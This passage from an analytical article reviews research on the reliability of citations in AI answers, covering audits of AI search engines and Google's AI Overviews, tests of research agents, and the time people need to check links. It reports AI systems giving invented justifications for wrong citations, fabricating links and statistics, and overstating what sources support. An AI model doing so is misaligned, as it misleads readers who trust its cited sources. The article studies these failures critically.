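| Total | 12 | | 7 of 10 | 8 of 12 |

Recall is 7/10, or 70%. Six citations fully support their claims on their own, and two more count because claim 6 needs both of them, so precision is (6 + 2)/12, or 67%. The citation F1 score is 68%.

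If the system deletes the four citations that don't count, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 70%. A reader who spot-checks by following links would find every link sound, although three of the ten claims lack adequate support. To find those three, the reader would have to pick claims at random and count a missing link as a failure. Recall has the opposite weakness, because a system can raise it by citing everything it has. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the internet would have high recall and low precision.

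The scores also depend on how much credit a partly supported claim gets. Here the pump claim gets none, because its only citation doesn't support the number of failures. Another common rule gives half a point for each partial citation. Under that rule, the same summary's precision is 71%, which includes half a point for the pump claim's citation.

Researchers also disagree about which claims need a citation. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Xu and colleagues exclude statements that the system could not have taken from the sources it retrieved. In their data, 13% of statements came instead from the user's question, the system's own reasoning or the model's memory. One such statement gave the chemical formula of phenol, when the retrieved text mentioned only its molar mass.

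Leaving out such statements makes sense when judging how well a system cites the texts it was given. The stricter rule is better for a reader who wants to check the answer, because a fact from the model's memory has no supporting passage and is therefore harder to check than the rest.

### The 2023 audit of four search engines

Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, four commercial search engines that answered questions in prose with citations. They collected the answers in late February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries for each engine. Of these, 700 were past Google searches from the NaturalQuestions dataset, in seven groups according to the kind of answer that Wikipedia offers. The other 750 came in equal parts from five sources:

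- essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford
- debate questions written by a language model
- old questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five"
- new questions from the same forum, which the researchers put to the engines within five minutes of posting
- keyword searches based on the titles of WikiHow articles

The new Reddit questions were meant to detect engines that did well only by finding the original thread and copying its answers. Copying made little difference, as average recall was 48.5% on the old questions and 46% on the new ones.

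The judges were 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test with individual feedback. They first saw each answer without its citations and rated how fluent and useful it seemed on a five-point scale. Then they removed the sentences that didn't need a citation, such as questions to the user. Finally, they opened the cited web pages and judged each citation and each sentence. They spent about four minutes on each answer and earned one dollar for each answer with citations.

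| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 4.50 |

About half of the sentences had full support, and about a quarter of the citations failed. YouChat rarely cited anything, which greatly lowers the average recall; the other three engines average 65%. NeevaAI is hard to compare with the others because it declined to answer 23% of the queries.

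The two measures differed widely for Bing Chat. A reader who checked its links at random would have found nine out of ten sound, but about four in ten of its sentences lacked full support.

All the engines did better on questions that a single web page could answer. Average recall was 66% for searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph and 44% for the All Souls essay questions. Precision fell less, from 82% to 68%. For 99.5% of the sentences with at least partial support, the judges were able to copy out the relevant sentences from a cited page, so links to exact spans would have been possible.

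Liu and colleagues found that the engines with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision and −0.53 with citation recall. They attributed this to copying. Engines with higher precision stayed closer to the wording of their sources, so their sentences were supported but didn't always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely followed two web pages about biological evolution, while YouChat gave a sensible answer about society but cited nothing.

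The finding is weaker than a correlation of −0.96 suggests. The four engines' averages in the table are enough to reproduce the coefficients, so they describe only four data points. Most of the pattern comes from the difference between Bing Chat and YouChat, while NeevaAI and Perplexity lie close together in the middle. The coefficients also don't show that, within one engine, the more useful answers had worse citations, and Liu and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between useful answers and reliable citations. But people in the audit who rated the answers without seeing the citations gave YouChat the highest marks, so the impression an answer makes is a poor guide to how well its citations support it.

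### How reliably people and models judge support

All of these percentages depend on the judges. Liu and colleagues had three people judge the same 250 answers. Any two agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, and equally often on whether a sentence had full support. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on full support about half the time, since about half of all sentences had it. Agreement was similar in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), at 88% on 49 claims.

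A larger comparison found much less agreement between people and a model. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on answers from 45 systems. Both chose between full, partial and no support for 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its first cited passage, and they agreed on 56% of them. The human judges found no support in 35% of pairs and GPT-4o in 18%, but the two ranked the systems in a similar order. A model judge is therefore fairly useful for deciding which system cites better, but less useful for estimating how many citations lack support.

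It isn't clear that the original human judges were right when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. But the new judge's most common verdict on these pairs was full support, while GPT-4o's was partial support and the original judges' was no support.

Some human mistakes came from careless reading, such as missing a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. In other cases, people seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic and found support that wasn't in the text. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or gave partial credit because the passage had the same theme. On a separate set of topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their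 own, and agreement was 72%. The model's verdict may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it.

Li and colleagues had found similar weaknesses in earlier models using AttributionBench, which combines examples from seven datasets. The cited passage supports the claim in half of the examples, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored about 80% after training on such examples. On questions written by experts in their own fields, no model scored much above 60%. In a sample of 321 errors by GPT-3.5, two thirds came from overlooking or misreading details. Asking the model to be more careful hardly improved its overall score, because it accepted fewer bad citations but rejected more good ones.

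Another 27% of those errors raised doubts about the test. The annotators had seen whole web pages, while the model saw only the excerpts they had copied out. In one example, the annotators had marked a claim about Ireland's last World Cup as supported, but the excerpt alone didn't establish it. A reader who clicks on a span also sees only an excerpt, and may reasonably reject a claim that someone who had read the whole page would accept.

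People agree more when they have detailed guidelines and examine all the available sources. Xu and colleagues asked annotators to list what was wrong with each statement's citations and then rate those citations from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.77, and 62% of the ratings were 5.

Across whole answers, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with citation F1 from an entailment model, the standard kind of automatic score, which ALCE uses. A new method that had GPT-4o apply criteria like the annotators' reached 0.67. The comparison favours the new method because the human ratings also took account of redundant citations and better sources, which entailment models ignore. Still, the weak correlation is a reason to give little weight to small differences in citation F1.

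A more recent test uses legal citations, which often give a particular page of a case as well as the case itself. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and made some of them wrong by substituting another case or changing only the page number. Verma then asked fourteen configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to decide whether the cited text supported the statement.

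| What was wrong with the citation | Errors caught in court opinions | Errors caught in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| The wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The models treated passages on the same topic as support. In one example, the statement quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". The altered citation led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 marked the citation as correct, and its explanation said that the page explicitly made the point about context, which it did not. GPT-5 gave a similar invented justification for about two thirds of the errors it missed. A reader who asks a model to check a link and then reads only its explanation could easily be misled.

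Telling the models to check the exact page helped them catch more wrong pages, but every model also rejected more correct citations. A simple text search would have caught some of the misses. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the statement contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time.

In the study's small human evaluation, three legal analysts judged 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the expected answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. A few of the altered citations may still have supported their statements by chance. If so, the models did slightly better than the table shows.

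The results give a rough idea of how much an automatic check could help a reader. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly rejected 13% of the correct citations. Suppose it checks 100 citations, 25 of them bad (about the rate in the 2023 audit), and every bad one is as hard to spot as a wrong page. It would flag 15 of the bad citations and about 10 of the good ones. Of the 75 it passed, 10 would still be bad, an error rate of about 13% instead of 25%.

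## How often citations in current AI answers hold up

The 2023 audit, in which about a quarter of the citations failed, is too old to show how today's systems cite. The results of newer audits are hard to reconcile. Three teams examined Google's AI Overviews in 2025 and 2026 and found that 11%, 33% and about 43% of claims were unsupported.

AI Overviews are summaries written by Google's Gemini models that appear above ordinary search results and link to web pages. Google reports that they have 2.5 billion monthly users, so they are probably the most widely read source-linked summaries.

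### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no retrieved page mentioned the claim. For another 4.1%, a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with each other. For example, one overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but its source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

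Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google on 16–18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic health conversations, and averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search. The team treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, and a classifier called HallOumi compared each statement with only the pages Google had linked to it. HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check, which the team corrected to 56.7% to allow for the classifier's mistakes. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no link. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the linked pages advised.

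The AI company Oumi carried out the third audit, of Google's AI Overviews, for the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. Oumi used SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of more than 4,000 short factual questions. It ran the questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the harder ones, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to the Times report, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

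Webb's breakdown doesn't quite match this. The 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, including wrong ones, and they come from only 158 questions for which Oumi could check the overview in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. In Oumi's larger February sample of 1,609 questions, 57% of the correct answers had at least one unsupported claim. So the Times's figure for Gemini 3 is about right, but the evidence that things got worse is weaker than it sounds. The rise from 37% to 56% is unlikely to be chance, even with 158 questions, but the questions Oumi could check in both rounds may not be typical.

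| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2026 | September 2026 | February 2026 |
| Model | Gemini, version not given | Gemini, version not given | Gemini 3 |
| Searches | Trending searches, half of them about sport | Long health questions | Short factual questions |
| Unit | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point | Claim, and whole overview |
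| Text checked | All pages cited anywhere in the overview | Pages linked to that statement | Only the passages that the links point to |
| Unreadable pages | The claim still counts, often as unsupported | The statement is left out unless another linked page supports it | The whole question is left out |
| Supported | 89% of claims | 57% of linked statements | 67% of claims |
| Overviews with full support | 42% | Not reported | 39%, counting only correct ones |

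### Why the figures differ

The last two rows of the table show that Xu and colleagues found far more of the individual claims supported than Oumi did, but nearly the same share of overviews fully supported. This is because the overviews Xu and colleagues audited had about 13 claims each, while those in Oumi's audit had three, and a longer answer has more chances to include something unsupported. Xu and colleagues' findings can be accurately described as either "one claim in nine is unsupported" or "more than half of overviews contain an unsupported claim", although the second sounds much worse.

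How much text the judge reads probably matters more. Suppose an overview links a claim to page A, but the fact is on page B, which the overview links to two lines later. Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. Oumi would count it only if the fact appeared in the exact passage that the link to page B points to. A reader who clicks the link next to a claim is doing roughly what Agnoli and colleagues did. To check the claim by Xu and colleagues' rule, the reader would have to open every link in the overview, typically eight.

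Sometimes the support for a claim is on a page that the answer doesn't cite, so a reader can't find it from the links. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined how ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek use web search. They found that a "non-trivial fraction" of claims matched pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited.

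The share of claims counted as cited can depend heavily on how far a citation is allowed to be from its claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, reports this share for several allowed distances, or "attribution windows". For the same GPT-4.1 mini answers, the share is 48% with the narrowest window and 86% with the widest.

The 56.7% for health questions also leaves out statements with no link. If those count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, only about 40% of the factual statements the team could assess had support. Xu and colleagues give no separate figure for claims without links because they compared every claim with all the cited pages.

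Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder than the trending searches. That may explain some of the gap, but in their data, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, because health was the best-supported topic in the audit by Xu and colleagues. In that audit, 95% of health claims were supported, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

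The audits also treat inference differently. Xu and colleagues accept claims that a page doesn't state but the judge can infer from it. These claims make up 4.4% of the total, so rejecting them would raise the unsupported share from 11% to about 15%, still far below the figure for health questions. Agnoli and colleagues are lenient in another way, because they pass a paragraph if at least half of its factual sentences pass. A stricter rule would make their result worse. Oumi used a newer version of HallOumi that has separate labels for inferences, embellishments and common knowledge, but Webb doesn't explain which labels count as support.

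Unreadable pages could shift all three results. Xu and colleagues didn't collect text from social media, so a claim that rests on a Facebook post or a YouTube video usually counts as unsupported. If all the claims this might affect were supported, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. The overviews also gave current temperatures and forecasts, but the cited pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them, which is the main reason only 48% of claims about climate and weather passed. Agnoli and colleagues instead set aside 2,618 statements because a linked page was unreadable and the others gave no support. Depending on what those pages contained, the uncorrected 47% could be from 39% to 56%.

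The last difference is how often the automatic judges are wrong. Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts for Xu and colleagues and agreed with 98 of them. In the other two, Grok had overrated the support for the claim. But Grok first had to split the overviews into claims, and it missed about 17% of the facts in them, so nobody knows how well supported those facts are.

HallOumi was much less accurate. Human coders disagreed with it on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of these they found support that it had missed. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that the coders considered supported (its *sensitivity*) and 90.9% of those they considered unsupported (its *specificity*). The correction uses both rates:

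Corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the audit's numbers, this is (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670, or 56.7%. Because the two rates come from only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. Oumi checked its judge on an even smaller sample of 25 accurate overviews, where it wrongly rejected about 3% and wrongly accepted none.

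Nobody has applied two of these methods to the same overviews, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The health audit's method is the most relevant for someone who plans to spot-check by clicking on links, because it tests each link where the reader finds it. But the audit also has the least reliable judge and the least typical questions.

### Google's reply

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that Oumi's audit had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

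Wrong answers in the benchmark would affect the 91% accuracy figure, but not the check of whether a linked passage supports a claim, which doesn't use the benchmark's answers. Webb adds that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google prefers.

The complaint about the questions is stronger. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed to answer, and it designed the benchmark for models without web access. One question was when Bob Marley's home became a museum, which people don't often ask Google. The overview gave the wrong year and linked to a Facebook post without the date, a vague travel blog and a Wikipedia article that gave two different years. The audit of trending searches is better evidence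 for ordinary use. In that audit too, fewer than half of the overviews had support for every claim.

### Supported claims and correct answers

Agnoli and colleagues also found that well-supported overviews did not give better medical answers, as judged by the grading criteria that physicians wrote for each HealthBench question. The share of supported statements had a correlation of 0.01 with the combined score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with no links scored 40.4% on average, and those with links scored 39.2%.

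Agnoli and colleagues offer three explanations, which their data can't separate:

- The web pages themselves may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus.
- Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, so that the pages have little effect on the answer.
- The system may write the answer first and then look for pages that fit.

In the last two cases, the links would not be faithful citations, since the model didn't use the pages to produce the claims.

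There are also more ordinary reasons to expect a low correlation. Each overview had only three or four statements that HallOumi could check, and HallOumi missed about a quarter of the supported ones, so the support score for a single overview is very rough. That noise could easily hide a real but modest relationship. Among shorter questions, which are more like normal searches, the correlation was 0.06. Another problem is that GPT-4.1 graded the medical scores. Missing content also accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and an overview can omit content however good its links are.

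Good links therefore don't show that a health answer is sound overall. An overview can reflect its sources accurately and still leave out a symptom that needs hospital care. But checking a particular claim can still be useful. The parent who was told to keep the child awake would have learned from opening the links that none of the pages gave this advice.

About 9% of the overviews had no links. The share was 18% for questions the team classed as high-risk and 6% for low-risk ones. Question length explains part of this gap. Among shorter questions, the shares were 7.5% for high-risk and 4.3% for low-risk.

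### Research agents

Research agents read more pages than a search engine summary does and write longer reports, so their links have more to carry. In tests published in May 2026, Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports with the help of web search. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for the 11 commercial models:

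| Model | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
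| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The three open-source models scored between 24% and 51% on facts, and most of the time they failed to produce a cited report. A reader who only glances at the linked pages would judge the commercial models very favourably, because nearly all their links open pages about the right subject.

However, the figures for facts are probably too low, because the test applies a link at the end of a passage to all the earlier sentences in the passage that have no link of their own. Suppose a report says, "The plant had a difficult spring. One pump failed in March. The operator has since replaced the seal." If the only link is at the end and goes to a page about the new seal, the test counts three citations and fails two of them. The writer may have meant the link only for the last sentence. The other two sentences would still lack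 support, but the test would be counting missing links as bad ones.

The judge also has to fail any citation it is uncertain about. It checks one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two sources can fail on both. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people afterwards.

The number of questions is unclear too. The paper gives it as 130, but some of the percentages it lists for how often each model produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. All of the percentages fit 30 questions per model. With so few questions, the exact ranking of the models in the middle of the table means little.

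Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of *tool calls*, the steps in which an agent uses a tool such as web search, and found that support fell as the agents searched more.

| Maximum tool calls | Facts supported, GPT-5.4 | Facts supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The paper attributes the decline to information overload: a model combining more pages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but there could be another cause. If an agent that searches more also writes longer passages between links, the test would apply each link to more sentences, and the score would fall even if the agent chose its links just as well. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, so the 79% for GPT-5.4 could be as few as 11 out of 14. The trend in both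 models is consistent enough to take seriously, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

Other tests of research agents have produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench (2025) was 78–94%, depending on the system. On DRACO, a benchmark from February 2026, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

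Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so harder questions probably don't fully explain their lower scores. Rao and colleagues note that DeepResearch Bench assumes every cited page can be retrieved, but leaving out dead links would make little difference to models whose links work at least 94% of the time. The remaining possible explanations are the rules for pairing sentences with links, the strictness of the judge and the models themselves, since DeepResearch Bench tested an earlier generation. The newer models are unlikely to be so much worse, so the rules and the judge probably account for most of the gap.

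### Dead and invented links

Rao and colleagues checked only whether cited pages exist. They requested each address and, if the request failed, searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy. If they found one, they classed the link as stale; otherwise, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address.

For ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, between 5% and 18% of links were dead, and between 3% and 13% of all links appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates of both. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10% dead links, but only 3.5% of its links were apparently invented, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. Every dead link from GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models seemed to be invented. In a second test, on questions from 32 academic fields, 4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links were dead, compared with 8% of GPT-5.1's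 and 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Claude's rate in medicine was 17%.

The share of invented links is an estimate because the Wayback Machine doesn't save every page. A real page that it missed would count as invented if it later disappeared. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they left out pages that block automated visitors, but nearly all of those pages were live when they checked them in a real browser.

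Web search has made invented links rarer, but it has done less to ensure that cited sources support the statements attached to them. In the SourceCheckup study of medical questions (Wu and colleagues, 2025), only 40–70% of the links from models without web access were valid. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its statements were not supported by their sources, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement.

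Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests web addresses and let them replace the links that failed. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10–20%, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but when the team tried a sample of these in a browser, 89% led to a live or blocked page. The first premise, that the link opens the passage it names, is therefore achievable even on the open web, at least as far as opening the page.

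### Where the errors enter

Many research systems pass text between several agents. A *searcher* finds and summarizes web pages, a *researcher* turns the results into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. At each step, an agent can alter facts or lose citations.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in three open-source systems to the agent that introduced them. A language model took each sentence in the final report that its citations did not support and compared it with the material the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had passed on the material correctly, the model checked the agent that had supplied it, and so on until it found the source of the error. The method agreed with human classifications on 76% of 50 sentences.

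The systems varied widely in citation recall on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench. Citations supported 58.7% of the claims in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit runs on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and often attached a made-up statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored about as well for overall quality as those of MS-Agent, which uses several versions of GPT-5.

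In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached the final report, even though it made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher. Some of the researcher's notes never reach the report, and the orchestrator writes every sentence of it.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, meaning that the agent's material didn't support the sentence. In the rest, the agent had support for what it wrote but left out the citation, cited too few of the sources or relied on notes that had no citations. In all of these cases, a reader who opens the link finds that the page doesn't support the claim, but with AI-Q the cause would more often be a faulty citation than an invented fact. In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, so a reader who finds an unsupported claim has good reason to suspect that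 it was invented.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with excerpts from the original pages, and the other added an instruction not to use information without citations. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, a gain not much larger than the margin of error. But citation precision also rose, from 88% to 94% with the excerpts and to 91% with the instruction.

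Even before the changes, someone following AI-Q's links would have found nearly nine in ten of them sound, although about a third of the claims lacked adequate support. Bing Chat showed the same pattern in 2023.

### Newer models

Most of these audits cover models that their makers have since replaced. The most recent large test, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026), includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike those audits, it measures whether a report's conclusions are stronger than its sources justify, which the researchers call *smoothing*. For instance, one report concluded that a newer way of generating images was more promising than an established one. In one cited paper, people did prefer the newer method's images, but the newer method lost another test in the same paper.

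Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing by first having a language model extract a report's main conclusions. One agent then searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches for evidence that limits or contradicts it. After sorting the evidence by topic, a judge rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading and 4 or more severe. The table shows the range across four sets of questions.

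| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% |

These percentages can't be compared with the 39–77% from Onweller and colleagues. They cover only conclusions, which are the hardest claims to support, and an agent told to find counter-evidence in many research papers will usually find some. The differences between systems are more informative because all of them were tested the same way.

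Singha Roy and colleagues think that agents smooth more when they don't read their sources properly, and note that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was also one of the two systems that smoothed least, so reading habits can't be the main reason some systems do better than others. Smoothing is hard to catch by spot-checking, because the linked page may well support the conclusion, while the reason for doubt may be in another document that the report cites elsewhere.

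Newer models are very good at quoting sources word for word. *Verifiable by Construction* examined how well models back up clinical claims with such quotations. With the narrowest attribution window, Claude Opus 5 gave a quotation that passed the word-for-word check for 98% of its claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash for all 612 of its claims, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for 34%. The check doesn't show whether a quotation supports the claim.

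As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published citation audit of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

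## What it costs to check a link, and how well people judge

To check a link, a person has to find the passage, read enough around it to understand it, and decide whether it supports the claim. The third premise is that this takes less time than reading the source and that people usually judge correctly. Researchers have mostly timed people who had agreed to do this work, often for pay, so the results describe what willing readers can do.

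### Finding, reading and judging

A more specific link mainly reduces the first two parts of the effort of checking. Slobodkin and colleagues compared links to short spans with links to whole documents and timed their annotators.

| Text | Link | Average length of cited text | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 844 tokens | 47 seconds |
| Summaries | Spans | 75 tokens | 22 seconds |
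| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 59 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Spans | 48 tokens | 35 seconds |

For the answers, the spans were 45 times shorter than the documents, but checking against them took only 41% less time. A token is about three quarters of a word, so reading a 2,153-token document at Brysbaert's average rate would take nearly seven minutes. The annotators took one minute, so they must have skimmed or searched. The 48-token spans would take about nine seconds to read, but the annotators took 35. They presumably spent much of the remaining time reading and judging the claim, and a narrower link can't reduce that time.

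Judging takes longer when the claim is further from the wording of its source. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions mostly in word-for-word quotations, then rewrite each answer as a paraphrase, a shorter version and a version with added information. All the versions drew on the same quotations, so the evidence was about equally easy to find. As the answers moved from quotation towards free synthesis, people took up to three times as long to verify the cited information. Worledge and colleagues explain that the reader of a quotation only has to make sure it isn't out of context, while the reader of a paraphrase also has to check the rewording. But the perceived usefulness of the answers also rose over the same range, by as much as 200%.

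Better tools for finding evidence may not help with judging it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, gave 18 people summaries of 60 news articles, with each claim linked to its evidence. The links stayed the same, and only the arrangement of the articles on the screen changed. When a map that placed articles by their relevance to the summary replaced a plain list, the time for ten tasks fell from 12.3 to 8.2 minutes and the average score rose from 6.3 to 8.6 out of 10.

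Nearly all the improvement was in finding topics and relevant articles. In three of the tasks, people had to identify which articles supported or contradicted a sentence, or which claim had no support. The layout had no significant overall effect on accuracy in any of these three, although with 18 people the study could have missed a modest effect. In one of them, people using the map were more confident than people using the list but no more accurate.

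### When checking takes less time than reading

Let *R* be the time it takes to read the source and *S* the time it takes to read the summary. Each check costs *f* for finding the passage, *c* for reading its context and *j* for judging. Someone who reads the summary and checks *k* claims saves time as long as

*k* < (*R* − *S*) ÷ (*f* + *c* + *j*)

The 30-page inspection report takes about 50 minutes to read. A summary of it with twenty claims might have 350 words and take a minute and a half. At 35 seconds per check, the slower of the two times for spans, the manager could make 83 checks before reading the report became quicker. Checking all twenty claims would take under 12 minutes. At the two and a half minutes per check assumed earlier, the manager could make only 19 checks before reading became quicker. Checks on a technical report could easily take closer to that long, since the annotators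 were checking fairly ordinary text.

Summarizing a short source saves little reading time. In the Traceable Text study of medical records by Kambhamettu and colleagues, a typical note had 300 words and its summary 150. At an average reading speed, the note takes 76 seconds and the summary 38, which leaves time for one check. Clinicians whom the team asked to validate such summaries in full took 10 to 25 minutes for each one, but they were also checking the links and proposing corrections. If each summary had about 16 links, the average in the team's audit, they spent about 40 to 95 seconds per link.

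The formula assumes the reader would otherwise read the source. For someone who would otherwise accept the summary unchecked, every check adds time. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), an explanation that doesn't make checking easier shouldn't be expected to reduce over-reliance.

The formula also counts all checks equally, whether or not they reach the right verdict. A one-second glance at the word "two" in the line about the pump alarms would make the summary look very quick to check.

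### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, measured how quickly and accurately people checked AI output. They recruited 162 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and showed them three popular-science articles about threatened animals. An AI system had extracted five details from each article: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each of the 15 details as correct or incorrect.

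The system's own answers were all accurate, so the team had the same model write plausible wrong ones and used these about 30% of the time. For an article about the capercaillie, a Scottish bird, the wrong answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada.

The participants were in three groups of 54. Only the first group could open the full article, which they had as a searchable PDF. The second had the three paragraphs that BM25, a standard keyword-based search method, ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third had an explanation of the answer written by an AI model. The team excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the supporting material, so the results come from people who looked at the evidence.

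| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
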